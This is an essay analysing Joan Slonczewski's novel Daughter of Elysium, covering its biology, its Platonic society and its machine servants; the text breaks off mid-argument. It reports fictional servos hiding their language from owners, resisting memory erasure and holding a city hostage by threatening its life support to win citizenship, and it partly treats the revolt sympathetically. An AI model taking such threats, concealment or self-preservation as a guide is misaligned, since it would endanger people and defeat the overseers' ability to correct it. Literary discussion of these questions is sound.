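# Joan Slonczewski's Daughter of Elysium and the rights of its robot servants

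## What is Daughter of Elysium, and how does biology shape its world?

*Daughter of Elysium* (1993) is a science fiction novel by the American microbiologist Joan Slonczewski. Most of it takes place on Shora, an ocean moon. Humans who live for about a thousand years occupy twelve floating cities, where machines do almost all of the work. An older people lives around the cities on rafts of living wood. Late in the story the machines revolt and claim citizenship.

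Slonczewski, who uses the pronoun "they", is a professor of biology at Kenyon College in Ohio and co-wrote a widely used microbiology textbook. They became known as a novelist with *A Door into Ocean* (1986), in which Shora's raft people face an invasion and refuse to fight. *Daughter of Elysium* is the second of the four novels in the Elysium Cycle. Bruce Clarke calls the novels "largely freestanding" in *Posthuman Biopolitics* (2020), so a reader can begin with this one.

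William Morrow published *Daughter of Elysium* in hardcover in 1993, and AvoNova published the paperback in 1994. Phoenix Pick reissued the book in 2009, according to The Science Fiction of Joan Slonczewski's page on *Daughter of Elysium*, though the copyright notice is dated 2010. The magazine *Galaxy's Edge* ran the whole novel as a serial. The first instalment came out in July 2017, according to the listing in Author Wars' *Daughter of Elysium (Part 1)*, and the last in July 2018.

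### The Windclans and their neighbours

The story follows a family from the planet Bronze Sky who come to Helicon, one of the floating cities. Raincloud Windclan, a translator, is there to help the city's government talk to a hostile empire. Her husband Blackbear, a doctor, wants to learn how the city's people live so long. They bring their daughter Hawktalon, who is about seven, and her small brother Sunflower, and a baby arrives later. On Bronze Sky, women do the fighting and men raise the children, so Blackbear takes the children to the laboratory with him every day.

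There are a lot of peoples to keep straight:

- The Clickers, the Windclans' own people, farm the volcanic hills of Bronze Sky and call their women goddesses. Partway through the novel a crater lake there releases a cloud of carbon dioxide that kills more than two thousand people, most of Blackbear's birth family among them. (Lake Nyos in Cameroon did the same thing in 1986, and killed about 1,700.)
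- The Sharers are Shora's native people. All of them are female, they refuse violence, and they are expert at shaping living things.
- The Elysians are the long-lived, sterile humans of the floating cities.
- The Valans come from the neighbouring world of Valedon. They once invaded Shora, and according to Barbara Summerhawk, in *He, She or It*, an essay on machines and gender in fiction, they manufacture the Elysians' machine servants.
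- The Urulites of Urulan live under a warrior emperor. They keep slaves, and they keep their women behind masks.
- The people of L'li, the world from which Bronze Sky's settlers came, are poor. They have taken Elysian loans, and in return they have held back emigration.

Most of these worlds belong to the Free Fold, a league that decides who counts as a citizen. Urulan has stayed outside it for more than two centuries, and when the story opens the league believes Urulan has missiles that can cross between stars. The loss of two Valan freighters brings war closer. Raincloud joins a secret mission to Urulan, and the mission's satellites find no missiles. The Urulite minister Zheron had told the Elysians this years before, but nobody believed it. Zheron then decided the false reputation was useful, reasoning that "imaginary missiles may be preferable to real ones" because they cost less to maintain.

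With the missiles gone, the negotiators still have to deal with a dispute about biology that stems from how Elysians come into being.

### The price of a thousand years

Elysian life begins outside a mother's body. The Elysians alter about a thousand genes in each embryo, and the treatment succeeds in nine embryos out of ten. That is a high success rate for so many changes. If the changes were independent and a single failure spoiled an embryo, each change could go wrong only about once in ten thousand attempts.

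As a side effect, the treatment leaves adults unable to have children, so the city must produce its next generation artificially. The children grow up in a shon, a communal nursery whose name appears in Elysian surnames such as Anaeashon and Letheshon. A treaty with the Sharers limits the number of children. Jack Deighton notes in a review, *Daughter of Elysium by Joan Slonczewski*, that this limit is meant to keep the Elysian population steady.

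To keep its population steady, a town needs twelve or thirteen births a year for every thousand residents if people live eighty years, but only one if they live a thousand. Sterility therefore seems to be something the system depends on rather than a defect in it. Clickers think it self-indulgent to have children less than three years apart, but even a woman who had one every three years for three centuries would have a hundred children.

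Blackbear wants his own people to have the long life without the sterility, and he works toward this on what the Elysians call the Fertility Project. Whether the two can be separated is a real question in biology, and Slonczewski illustrates the difficulty with a plausible example, a mutant worm that lives twice as long as normal but lays a fifth as many eggs.

### The worm

Slonczewski's worm, which lives twice as long as normal and lays a fifth as many eggs, closely resembles a real mutant of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that normally lives for two or three weeks and lays around three hundred eggs. In 1988 David Friedman and Thomas Johnson described a mutation in a gene they named *age-1*. At 25°C it raised the worms' average lifespan by 65 per cent and the maximum from 22 days to 46. It also appeared to cut their fertility by about three quarters. When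 they crossed the mutants with other worms, long life and low fertility were inherited together, which suggested a single cause.

Evolutionary theory gave good reasons to believe in the link. Suppose a normal worm lays 300 eggs and a long-lived mutant lays 60, and all of them survive to breed. After three generations the normal line outnumbers the mutant line by 125 to 1. The mutant's extra weeks of old age don't close the gap, because it has finished laying by then. George Williams had argued in 1957 that natural selection should therefore favour genes that help an animal breed early, even if they harm it later. Thomas Kirkwood added in 1977 that an animal has a limited supply of energy and can't use the same energy both to repair its body and to produce offspring. Most wild animals die of something else before they are old, so building a body to last usually wastes energy.

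In 1993, the year the novel came out, however, Johnson and two colleagues reported that they had separated the two traits in *age-1* worms, so this example no longer held. The low fertility came from a different defect, close enough on the same chromosome that the two were usually inherited together. That December, Cynthia Kenyon (no connection with the college) and colleagues announced that mutations in another gene, *daf-2*, could make worms live more than twice as long while staying active and fertile. The paper came too late to have shaped the book.

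None of this refuted Williams or Kirkwood. In 2000 a group led by Gordon Lithgow, one of Johnson's co-authors on the 1993 paper, kept *age-1* mutants and normal worms in the same dishes. With plenty of food, the mutants did as well as the normal worms. When the researchers starved the worms at intervals, as happens in nature, the mutants dwindled within a few generations. So the mutation did carry a disadvantage, but it depended on conditions in the wild rather than being a fixed loss of eggs, and a well-fed animal could escape most of it. Elysians are about as well fed as any animal could be. On this evidence, Blackbear's hope is better founded than the novel's own worm suggests, though a human with a thousand altered genes is very different from a worm with one.

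### Embryos that nobody means to be born

Blackbear works on a gene named Eyeless. Some of his mutant versions might prevent a heart disease that strikes certain Elysians at around age three hundred, which is early for them. To find out, he needs to see how a mutant version acts in a developing body. Because the Elysians will not experiment on human embryos, they use "simbrids", embryos that combine human, chimpanzee and gorilla genes.

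Blackbear's version of the gene differs from the original at 23 positions in a stretch of 300 bases, the "letters" of DNA. He and a student named Pirin send in molecular machines to change the letters one at a time rather than cut out the whole stretch. Each machine can store eight operations, so they need three. They inject the machines into a fertilised egg before its chromosomes condense for the first division, because nothing can get in after that. On the display, a machine creeps end over end along the DNA like a leech, stops at a cytosine, and begins to turn it into thymine by swapping one chemical group for another. Hawktalon, who has been doing her homework, points out that it will also need a methyl group.

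She is right, and the chemistry is mostly good. Cells can convert cytosine to thymine in just this way, and in 2016 David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced "base editors" that use the same first step. The passage simplifies a little by treating all four letters as interchangeable with small adjustments, when two of them are built on one ring of atoms and two on a pair of rings. Still, the entry *Slonczewski, Joan* in SFE, the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, reasonably calls the biological speculation "soundly based".

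By the third month, all but one of the embryos have developed defects, and the laboratory has terminated them. The last one will not reach term either, but it has fingers, forward-facing eyes and a turned-up nose, and it looks almost entirely human to Blackbear.

Worse, from Blackbear's point of view, research is not the main use of such embryos. On a visit to the Palace of Health, a hospital in orbit where the city keeps its incurable patients out of sight, he asks where all the transplanted organs come from. Pirin is surprised that he has to ask. They come from simbrids. Blackbear wonders aloud what would happen if one were born, and whether it might be intelligent. Pirin laughs and answers that the machine servants are intelligent too. Tulle, a senior scientist in the laboratory, takes the question more seriously. Society needs limits, Tulle tells him, and the Elysians prevent these births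 "for the same reason we cleanse our servos". (A servo is a machine servant, and to cleanse one is to erase its memory.)

On Urulan the same practice looks like murder. The Urulites' slaves are "sims", people of part-gorilla descent. Masters fathered children with their slaves for generations, so almost every free Urulite has a sim ancestor. The Emperor Rhaghlan's sim ancestry is visible. His mother, Bhera, is by Raincloud's estimate at least half gorilla, and she questions Raincloud shrewdly about the treaty. Blackbear guesses that the fetus in the laboratory is less than half ape. If ancestry is the measure, the creature the Elysians are growing for parts is more human than Bhera, with whom they are negotiating.

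At the banquet, the Elysian diplomat Verid gets around this by assuring Rhaghlan that Elysians hold all "viable" human life sacred. In Elysian the word means immune to ageing, which excludes every simbrid and every Urulite, as well as Raincloud. Raincloud can find no honest equivalent and leaves the word out of her translation. Zheron later tells Verid directly that the Elysians kill simian infants every day, and that sim blood is Urulite blood. Verid has no answer. The scene matters for the machines because it shows how Elysians deal with an awkward claimant. They define the protected class so that the claimant falls outside it, and then feel they have broken no rule.

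### A city built like a cell

The leech-like machine in the egg is also a servo. Slonczewski uses the same word for a molecule that edits DNA, a waiter, a talking house and a starship that repairs its own damage. The shared word fits the way the Elysians build, because their walls, furniture and many of their servants are made of nanoplast, a clay-like material packed with molecular machines that changes shape on command. When a door opens in Helicon, a seam appears in a blank wall, deepens, and pulls apart in wrinkles. The simbrid embryos also develop in nanoplast wombs.

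Helicon is laid out like a living cell. In a cell, small bubbles of membrane called vesicles carry cargo, a folded network of membrane called the endoplasmic reticulum makes and moves proteins, and the nucleus holds the DNA. In Helicon, people ride in vesicles through a "transit reticulum", and the government sits in the Nucleus. Slonczewski makes the parallel clear by using "reticulum" for both the cell and the city. When Blackbear looks into the egg, its interior has a "reticulum of molecular transport", and a few chapters later Raincloud comes home through a node of the transit reticulum.

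The novel's biology reflects Slonczewski's view of how living things relate to machines. In the interview that opens Clarke's collection, they contrast their work with cyberpunk, the computer-centred science fiction of the same period, which tended to treat flesh and machinery as opposites. In their view, molecular biology had already shown otherwise. A cell is full of molecules that walk, cut, copy and pump, and a biologist can call each of them a machine in the literal sense. If that is right, nobody can settle whether a nanoplast servant has a mind by pointing out that it consists of tiny mechanisms, because Blackbear does too.

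The Sharers instead use the same knowledge to build with organisms. When Elysian policy angers them, they protest by sending a pest. They once sent fruit flies, and during the novel they send a tough little tumbleweed that fills the streets and jams the cleaning machines.

### The Web, and Plato's city

Elysians and Sharers have a sacred text of sorts in common, *The Web*, a dialogue from Shora's past that Slonczewski wrote for the novel and placed between its parts. In the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (1993), Slonczewski describes *The Web* as a Socratic dialogue on compassion that "playfully parallels the Republic", and Elysium as a society that has put several of Plato's proposals into practice, including the common raising of children and the rule of "supposedly reluctant" philosophers.

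Elysium resembles Plato's republic in other ways. Plato's rulers are the Guardians, and Elysium's chief ruler is the Prime Guardian. In Book V of the *Republic*, nurses take the rulers' newborn children to a common nursery, and the authorities manage marriages to keep the number of citizens steady and hide defective infants in a secret place. Elysium's counterparts are its shons, its treaty, and its satellite hospital, where one patient, Arlen Papilishon, has had half a dozen heart transplants and jokes that Blackbear might send a great-grandson to visit some day.

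In *The Web*, a Sharer named Merwen plays the role of Socrates. In the second section, Cassi Deathsister, a Valan by birth whose father killed thousands of Sharers, questions her. They have already agreed that the Web, the whole community of living things, is worth more than any of its members, and that one should even be glad to die for it. (In Plato's milder version, Socrates wants happiness for the whole city rather than for any one class.) Cassi then remembers that Merwen once told her father that "even one death is too many", which seems to conflict with what they have agreed.

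Merwen proposes to examine the second idea as though it were an unknown berry that might be poisonous. She says that from the standpoint of the Web, only populations matter, and a single person matters no more than a single fish. Yet a mother with a newborn would let everything else vanish before she would lose the child, and people in love feel the same about each other. This is madness by the standard they have agreed on, but everyone hungers for it. Merwen's word for a being who can be loved in this way is something like "soul", and she calls such a being immortal, though she does not mean long-lived. When Cassi mentions that the people of Helicon hope to create a race of immortals, Merwen replies that immortality "is not for races, but for souls". She adds that memory makes a self. An animal that has seen a red spot on its face in a mirror will wonder, the next time it looks, where the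 spot has gone.

Merwen ends by maintaining both that nobody could exist without the Web and that the Web is worthless unless it reveals that each of us might be such a soul. Cassi objects that this is a paradox. Merwen half concedes the point and compares the two ideas to threads that cross in a cloth without meeting.

Merwen's argument has a gap. A mother's feeling that her child outweighs the world does not show that the child does, and Merwen never says how to choose when the good of the whole conflicts with the good of one person. But she bases a person's worth on being loved and having a remembered past, and neither requires a particular kind of body, human or otherwise. Her view is awkward for a city that routinely erases its servants' memories.

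At least one Elysian compares Elysians to servos. Kal, a teacher who visits Arlen every week, has spent ten years leading a class on the nature of the greatest good. When a student jokes that the greatest good is "to be a man", Kal replies that Elysians are no longer men or women, "only servos of flesh and blood", and that the question is therefore whom they serve. The discussion ends there because a servo waiter brings Blackbear a message.

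## How are the servos kept in service, and how do they become conscious?

A visitor to Helicon deals with servos all day. In the opening chapters the Windclans meet a talking house, medics, vendors, and trainsweeps, the small beetle-like machines that carry the trains of Elysian robes. Blackbear's laboratory has a simulator that can quickly run through the months of a real embryo's growth. Later servos include eight-limbed bodyguards called octopods, reporters shaped like lampposts, and a toybox that amuses Sunflower until he misses his mother and says he hates it.

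Valans make the servos, advertise them and sell them to the Elysians, who treat them as household goods. The Urulite language puts women in the same category. Its word for "goddess" means domestic property, and Raincloud makes a pun on it. When Verid negotiates on Urulan, the Elysians demand, among other things, that Urulan admit investigators to examine slavery and the abuse of women. Octopods guard the Elysian party during the negotiations. Attackers ambush the visitors in the street and burn two of the octopods, and Verid mentions the loss only as proof of how sharp the attackers were.

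Servos have a surprising amount of authority for household goods. After the disaster at Crater Lake, Blackbear's sight keeps blurring, and the house calls a medic. Two little servos examine his eyes, find nothing wrong, and diagnose severe mental strain. They blame it on his neglecting the hours Elysians set aside for visiting, even though he has just come from the funeral of his parents and six siblings. They suspend him from work for a month, and if he were a citizen they could also have him summoned to the Palace of Rest.

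The Elysians rely on this sort of judgment every day, yet many of them are sure that the servos exercising it are not conscious. In a conversation that Summerhawk quotes, an Elysian asks whether any tinkering should be forbidden on a human but allowed on a housekeeper. One of Blackbear's colleagues replies indignantly that humans are musical, and that they feel and imagine, whereas in a servo "it's not there to be tinkered with". Jerya, an Elysian leader, hopes that he is right, "for all our sakes".

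### "Please report my defect"

Servos help to police themselves. When one makes a mistake, it apologises and asks the person it is serving to report its defect. At the orbiting hospital, the door objects that Blackbear has no psychiatric exam on file. Tulle explains that foreigners like him don't need one because they are "used to morbidity". The door agrees and asks them to report its defect, though it had only applied a rule too strictly.

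The formula sounds like good manners, but a report can have serious consequences. On the way back from Urulan, Raincloud calls home and nobody answers, not even the house. The ship apologises and offers to report the defect. Raincloud tells it not to, because Public Safety might come and cleanse the house's network, and the family has spent months training the house to suit them. Ten minutes later the house calls back. It has been "out visiting all over town", it explains, since the shon is empty. (It seems to think of the Windclans' apartment as a small communal nursery.)

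Raincloud is saving herself trouble here, and she plans to scold the house. But the system depends on people reporting odd behaviour, and when they don't, a servo can keep getting odder. By this stage the house gossips, calls Raincloud "dear" and argues with her. When she books a passage to Bronze Sky, it warns her that her account is overdrawn and that Blackbear may have left there already, which turns out to be true. It even hints that it would like a vacation, and Raincloud tells it that it can have the place to itself in two weeks, when the family goes to a Sharer gathering.

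Elysians also call people "defective", including children who will age and the patients in the orbiting hospital. The word implies that a person fails to match somebody's design, and Blackbear and everyone he grew up with fail to match the Elysian one.

The word also affects how Elysians listen. Arlen Papilishon, the heart patient, complains to Blackbear that the light in her chamber is too bright, and the hospital, itself a servo, tells him that she has delusions. Blackbear asks it to check her eyes anyway. Once people class someone as defective, they can treat whatever that person says as a symptom instead of answering it. They can dismiss a servo that says something unexpected in the same way, and the servo is also supposed to turn itself in.

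The mildest remedy for a defective servo is to retrain it. Cleansing erases its memory, along with whatever self has formed there. According to Summerhawk, the Elysians wipe the memories of the Nanas, the servos that raise the city's children, every six months, even if no one has complained. Over the ten years that Kal's class has lasted, a Nana would have lost her memory twenty times.

The Elysians and the Valans also have a computer virus that can cleanse every servo at once. Using it would be a desperate measure, since servos fly the ships and run the hospital. A house loses months of training when it is cleansed, and the loss could be more serious for the machine that looks after Arlen.

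These precautions respond to a devastating war between people and their machine servants, which Summerhawk says humanity's home planet suffered centuries before the story begins. At the Crater Lake funeral, the High Priestess recalls a birthworld "swallowed up by the instruments of our own hands". The fear is reasonable enough, but it fits badly with the colleague's claim that there is nothing in a servo to tinker with. If he were right, a servo would have no self for the Elysians to erase. Tulle describes cleansing as one of the limits that society needs, like preventing the birth of simbrids. This counts against the possible defense that wiping a Nana merely clears out accumulated errors, as restarting a computer does.

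### Why the Nanas wake first

The Nanas probably have the most demanding job in the city. Summerhawk says they have to deal with all sorts of emergencies, lead the children in creative play, and teach them the ethics of Elysium. They are therefore among the most intelligent servos, and they become conscious before any of the others.

Caring for children might plausibly make a servo conscious. A waiter can get by on orders, but a Nana with a crying child has to work out what the child wants or fears. To teach children not to hurt others, she must also be able to apply that lesson to cases nobody has given her, eventually including how others treat her. Verid says afterwards that the city trained the Nanas for love and compassion because they could not have taught the children otherwise. The Sharers' word "learnsharer", which means both teacher and student, suits the Nanas.

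The Elysians made all the Nanas look female, with cartoon faces. Summerhawk finds it odd that such long-lived and intelligent people still think a child's carer should look like a woman. The Clickers would too, since raising children is men's work among them.

One Nana takes the name Cassi from *The Web*, a story she reads to the children, in which a young woman named Cassi Deathsister questions Merwen. Summerhawk points out that both Cassis are motherless. They have other things in common. The Cassi in the dialogue came to Shora from Valedon, as the servos do. She doesn't expect to bear a child, and after several years on the raft she still feels uncomfortable in Sharer dress. She is also trying to come to terms with a father who did terrible harm, and Merwen offers her an old saying that if someone does you an inconceivable wrong, you must call that person your best teacher. The saying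 might well matter to a Nana whose employers erase her twice a year, though an erasure could remove her memory of it.

It is unclear how Cassi retains anything when servos are wiped every six months. The schedule suggests that somebody once decided a self would take longer than that to form. Either that person was wrong, or some part of Cassi survived a wipe.

Kal, the teacher, protects Cassi after that. After his partner's death, he registers her as his mate.

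This is a shrewd choice because a mate is a public position among Elysians. Mates introduce each other on formal occasions, as Iras does for Verid at Rhaghlan's court, and Blackbear feels that he shouldn't even look at Kal's students because he hasn't met their mates. Kal has given a servo a role that Elysian manners require a person to fill. Summerhawk describes the result as legal limbo. Cassi isn't a citizen, but nobody dares to tamper with her, and she has some freedom to look for meaning in her own life.

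The arrangement covers only one Nana, and it presumably depends on Kal's standing. Bhera, the emperor's mother, describes a similar loophole on Urulan, where daughters of part-gorilla descent escape slavery by wearing the mask that free women wear. Both loopholes leave the law unchanged for everyone else.

### Doggie

A trainsweep only holds silk off the floor and doesn't teach ethics, so it is harder to explain why one of them becomes conscious. This trainsweep leaves its owner and follows Hawktalon and Sunflower home, and later does so again. The Windclans recharge it and take it in. The children name it Doggie and call it "she", which Summerhawk attributes to their growing up in a world where the feminine comes first.

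Eventually Doggie's owner comes with a programmer to reclaim her. Hawktalon tells them that Doggie talks to the children all the time and has intelligence, feelings and even curiosity. The adults are shocked and sceptical, but they let the children keep her.

Curiosity is the best supported of the three qualities. A machine that only carried trains would follow people who wear them, but Doggie left one such person to follow two foreign children who don't. A programmer could reasonably suspect a faulty sensor the first time, though a fault explains her behavior less convincingly when she returns to the same two children.

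After that, Doggie goes almost everywhere with them. When Blackbear visits the hospital, he leaves the children in the butterfly garden with Doggie for company. He notices that Hawktalon is always off somewhere with Doggie and a waiter called Chocolate, and he guesses that the waiter's name explains the attraction. Doggie is getting much of the experience that a Nana gets from her work, but nobody is wiping Doggie's memory.

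In the passage Summerhawk quotes, Doggie becomes conscious while watching Sunflower. "A sense of knowing overloaded her network", and she thinks "I am", and then, "The boy is: I can be." She sees that the boy exists and applies the idea to herself. Merwen's monkey does something similar with a mirror, but it can learn only about its own face there.

Slonczewski tells this from inside Doggie's mind, so the reader knows that Hawktalon was right, while the owner and the programmer could judge only from Doggie's behaviour. The passage gives neither a mechanism nor a threshold for waking. The overload might cause the new thought or result from it. Presumably nobody expects the molecular servos that edit DNA to wake. But the ship that takes Raincloud to Urulan flies and repairs itself, which must be more complicated than carrying a robe, and it remains polite and dutiful for the entire voyage.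 If complexity were enough, the ship ought to have woken long before a trainsweep. Contact with children better explains which servos wake first, since the Nanas and Doggie both spend time with them, but this pattern doesn't show how a network comes to think "I am".

### Servo-squeak

Servos speak Elysian to people, but among themselves they use what Hawktalon calls "servo-squeak", which she sets out to translate. She builds her translator from the easily moulded nanoplast in the nursery where she plays. The Nanas cautiously try to talk her out of it because they sense that she is getting close.

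The Nanas would have no reason to protect squeak if it were only routine signalling, so they must already have something to hide. They know what could happen if an Elysian found out.

Hawktalon, a child of about seven, hears what the owners have missed for centuries. Summerhawk says this is because the children have no fixed ideas yet about where humans stop and machines begin. That seems right, but Hawktalon also spends hours playing with the servos and wants to know what her friends are saying to each other. An owner gives a servo orders and gets a courteous reply, so the owner knows servos only through the language of service.

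Hawktalon is also a translator's daughter, and her people's language has a click in it. Her baby sister is learning the click in these same months and practises it as a loud "Pop!", while Hawktalon eggs her on. So Hawktalon is used to the idea that a funny noise can be part of a word. Her parents hear some of it too. Blackbear notices that the house is getting chattier than ever, but he is waiting for an urgent call and cuts it short.

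By now Doggie is controversial enough that the Elysians may seize and cleanse her. The Windclans help get her out of the city to one of the Sharers' rafts. The Sharers take her in, and they are the first people to accept servos as sentient beings. Accepting them is probably easier because the Sharers have so little use for such machines. Small insects called clickflies carry their messages, so they give up nothing by admitting that a servo has a mind. Cassi wonders why she didn't think of the Sharers before, and tells Doggie that they "will shelter us all".

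Cassi then gives Doggie the Sharers' language from her own memory, so Doggie can understand her hosts. If servos can pass memories to one another like this, a Nana could leave hers with a friend before a wipe and get them back afterwards. Summerhawk doesn't mention this possibility, but it would help explain how the Nanas keep a secret for longer than six months.

Independence is harder to teach than a language. Doggie asks, "What is existence for, if not service?" Cassi hesitates, as if the question troubles her too, then answers that there is a higher service, but that Doggie can't understand it until she has learned to exist for herself. She tells Doggie that she belongs to the universe, as stars and butterflies do, and that she is also "a daughter of Elysium".

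The title comes from that name, which is a strange one for anyone from Helicon because Elysians don't have daughters and leave much of the raising of the city's children to Nanas like Cassi. The butterfly also fits, because Elysians wear butterflies on their trains, and Doggie's job was to carry those trains until she ran away.

Cassi never says what the higher service is. Kal didn't get an answer either when he asked his students whom the Elysians serve.

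Doggie's question reminded Summerhawk of her mother, who was widowed in the summer of 1995. Her mother had said that her life was taking care of her husband, and asked how she could go on alone. Summerhawk concludes that caring for others is a high virtue, but that it becomes a kind of enslavement when society, or a programmer, assigns it and leaves no choice. The comparison helps explain why a freed servant might feel lost rather than relieved. But it is limited, because Doggie was made as a trainsweep and, unlike Summerhawk's mother, has no earlier life to go back to.

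## How do the machines win citizenship, and do their arguments hold?

Blackbear's colleague Plin gives the plainest version of the Elysian position, which is that nobody may tamper with what makes a human being human, and that a servo has nothing human in it to tamper with.

The first part implies that cleansing a servo would be wrong if it did feel and imagine. Plin doesn't argue that people may do as they like with servos because they built or paid for them. The machines can therefore accept his principles and only have to show that servos feel and imagine. His evidence that they don't is his own certainty. He asks how anyone could "not feel the difference between a human and a machine". He also says that nobody would dare to tinker with what is human in a human, which is odd because his own laboratory rewrites the genes of embryos.

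### The revolt

In Summerhawk's account, the dispute over Doggie sets off the rebellion. The servos take one of the floating cities hostage and threaten to cut off its oxygen and other life support unless the humans recognise them as citizens. Cassi, the Nana under Kal's protection, leads the servos, who now go by the name nano-sentients. The book's cover copy, reproduced on the website The Science Fiction of Joan Slonczewski, calls them "vengeful", and Cassi at least has reason to want revenge.

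The Elysians could release their virus to cleanse the servos, but servos run the city, so cleansing them all would probably stop the air supply too. The machines have the advantage in this standoff because they don't need air.

Cassi negotiates with a Sharer named Heresha and offers peace if every Elysian human leaves Shora. Heresha replies that this "would be a barren peace" and that they need one the Elysian humans can share.

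The nano-sentients then debate whether to spare the humans. Cassi says bitterly that humans "murder their own children's teachers", meaning the Nanas whose memories the city wipes. Doggie answers that humans taught her to play. She transmits images of her games with the Windclan children, and soon other servos say they want to learn to play too. Cassi gives way to the majority.

Doggie hasn't rebutted Cassi, since a trainsweep's happy memories don't make up for centuries of erasures. But Doggie had once asked Cassi what existence was for, if not service, and play is a fair answer because nobody had assigned it to her. Play also gives the machines something to want from humans besides safety or revenge. Summerhawk credits Hawktalon and Sunflower with saving the day, and they do it at least partly through Doggie's memories of them.

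The Elysian leaders, now under Verid, decide to support citizenship. The Free Fold has yet to decide, and its Secretary comes to investigate the rebellion and test the servos for sentience. Cassi starts questioning the Secretary before she can speak. The Secretary is impressed, and the Fold recognises the nano-sentients as full citizens.

Verid had already told the emperor, Rhaghlan, at the banquet on Urulan that full membership in the Fold requires "full rights of citizenship for all the ..." (in the instalment published in Galaxy's Edge's *Issue 32*, 2018). Rhaghlan replies that women may take longer because they lack the capacity for warrior's honour, which he considers an essential basis for citizenship. Raincloud finds this absurd. Yet Elysium belonged to the Fold throughout the time it was erasing its Nanas, presumably because nobody thought of them as inhabitants.

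### Saying "I am"

"I am" was Doggie's first conscious thought, and in the interview that opens Clarke's collection Slonczewski turns the phrase into a general criterion. Their whole writing career, they say, has been about what it means to be human, and the answer they have found is "whatever can speak for itself and say, 'I am.'" They add that this means whatever defends its own identity. Applied to the servos, the argument runs:

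1. Whatever can say "I am" for itself, and defend its own identity, is human in the sense that matters for rights.
2. The nano-sentients do this.
3. So they are human in that sense, whatever their bodies are made of.

Slonczewski supports the first premise with the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", as the podcast Our Opinions Are Correct recounts in *Episode 91*. He first proposed a game in which a questioner tries to work out from written answers which of two hidden players is a man and which is a woman. He then replaced one player with a machine, which passes if the questioner can't reliably pick it out.

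Turing offered this as a test of thinking. Slonczewski draws a bigger conclusion, that whatever can convince us it is human "in effect is", and admits that the question is circular. People who already count as human decide whether a newcomer does, and the test doesn't show that they judge well. The Urulites do badly even at the original game. After fighting Zheron hand to hand, Raincloud asks whether he realises she is female, and he laughs and says anyone can see she isn't. The ladies of the court believe she is female only when they see her nursing a baby.

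Slonczewski's other support comes from Robert Heinlein's *Have Space Suit—Will Travel* (1958), in which a boy has to defend the human race before a court of alien species. As Slonczewski tells it, he appeals to great literature, science and architecture, convinces nobody, and finally argues that we have the right to exist because we demand to. In the novel he sounds more threatening, telling the judges that if they take away Earth's sun, humans will make another and hunt them down.

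Demanding something doesn't usually create a right to it. Slonczewski's defence is that the demand to exist comes before all others. Aristotle called humans political animals, and "if you don't exist, you have no politics". This explains why a claimant would start with that demand, but not why anyone should grant it.

One of the interviewers objected that all living things maintain themselves in some way, so if defending one's identity is enough, a bacterium mending its membrane might qualify. The interviewer asked whether Slonczewski meant only beings that can put the demand into words, to others who understand words. Slonczewski said yes, and that to be human is "to utter a demand to exist".

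Requiring a being to make this demand excludes bacteria, but it also excludes too much else. Raincloud's baby, who can say little more than "Pop!", fails the test, and so do animals. To humans, Doggie seemed to fail too until Hawktalon built the translator. Her thinking was the same before and after, so the test partly measured whether humans could understand her. A person who has lost the wish to live also makes no such demand, yet nobody concludes that they are no longer a person.

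In Mindplex's *AI Personhood… Now?* (2026), Slonczewski describes awareness as a spectrum with no cutoff at "adult" or "vertebrate", and says that even a fertilised egg can experience its surroundings and respond. This is hard to reconcile with requiring a being to utter a sentence before it has standing. The two views fit together better if saying "I am" is enough for standing but isn't required for it. Then others can speak for those who can't, as Hawktalon did when Doggie's owner came to collect her.

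The opposite error is to credit a machine that says "I am" and means nothing by it. A one-line program can print the words. The novel's servos say "I" from the start. When Verid asks whether the damaged ship will get her party home from Urulan, the ship replies in the first person that it can't say for sure, and nobody takes this for a claim to personhood. Slonczewski's condition about defending an identity helps here, because the servos' stock phrase, "please report my defect", does the reverse by inviting someone to correct the servo, and perhaps to erase it. When the same machines demand citizenship, they show a change that the word "I" alone wouldn't reveal. But the demand isn't proof of personhood, because a programmer could make a machine plead for its life as easily as apologise.

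Researchers have begun to test whether language models' statements about themselves depend on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had injected none. A report can therefore be real evidence about an internal state, but silence is weak evidence because the model missed most injections. Lindsey could check the answers only by knowing which thoughts had been injected. Nobody knows which pattern of activity, if any, goes with being conscious, so nobody can check a machine's "I am" in the same way.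 The words might show that a machine has some access to its own workings, but they can't show that it has subjective experience.

People disagree about what to conclude in the meantime. The legal scholar James Boyle, in *About the Book*, an introduction to his study of AI and personhood, grants that humans are no longer the only beings that produce fluent language, but states flatly that chatbots are not conscious. Slonczewski told Mindplex that anyone who claims to know whether an AI is self-aware is stating a personal belief without scientific evidence.

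### What the Nanas learned

Verid's argument doesn't depend on what the machines say about themselves. The city trained its waiters and transit systems to serve with care, she says, and its Nanas for love and compassion. "How could we not guess they would learn to love their own kind?" As a case for citizenship, it comes to this:

1. Nobody can raise children well without love and compassion.
2. The Nanas raise Elysium's children well.
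3. Love and compassion are among the things we value most in persons.
4. So the Nanas have what we value in persons, and we should treat them as persons.

The argument's weak point is the word "love", which can mean a way of behaving, such as noticing that a child is frightened and staying until the fear passes, or the feeling that usually lies behind that behaviour. The first two premises establish only the behaviour, which doesn't prove the feeling that the conclusion depends on, because a good enough imitation might comfort a child just as well.

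The best reply is in Verid's last sentence. The city had a use for Nanas who loved children, but not for Nanas who loved one another. Compassion imitated to please owners should appear only where the owners want it, and Cassi's anger on behalf of erased Nanas is of no use to any owner. That anger looks more like compassion that has spread to new cases, as it does in people. This is the sort of evidence Plin should have looked for, though it isn't proof, because a trained habit can spread too.

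The argument also covers fewer machines than the settlement does. It is strong for Nanas, weaker for waiters, and weaker still for a transit system, which can carry people safely without caring about them. Citizenship goes to the nano-sentients, the servos that have become conscious, so someone has to tell them apart from the servos that haven't, which is what the Secretary came to Elysium to do.

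### The Secretary's examination

Cassi asks the Secretary whether she is sure she is human, and whether she can prove it. She then asks which machines made the Secretary's food today and which nano-servos swim in her blood to destroy germs. She also asks which synthetic neurons learn the Secretary's twenty languages, work out the economics of the worlds she visits, adjust her moods for diplomacy, and do her thinking for her, "and perhaps your feelings, too."

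The order of the questions matters. A machine that cooks is no more a part of the Secretary than a stove is. Nano-servos in her blood do the work of white blood cells, but people don't think with their white blood cells. By the time Cassi reaches the neurons, she is talking about the Secretary's mind. The argument underneath seems to be:

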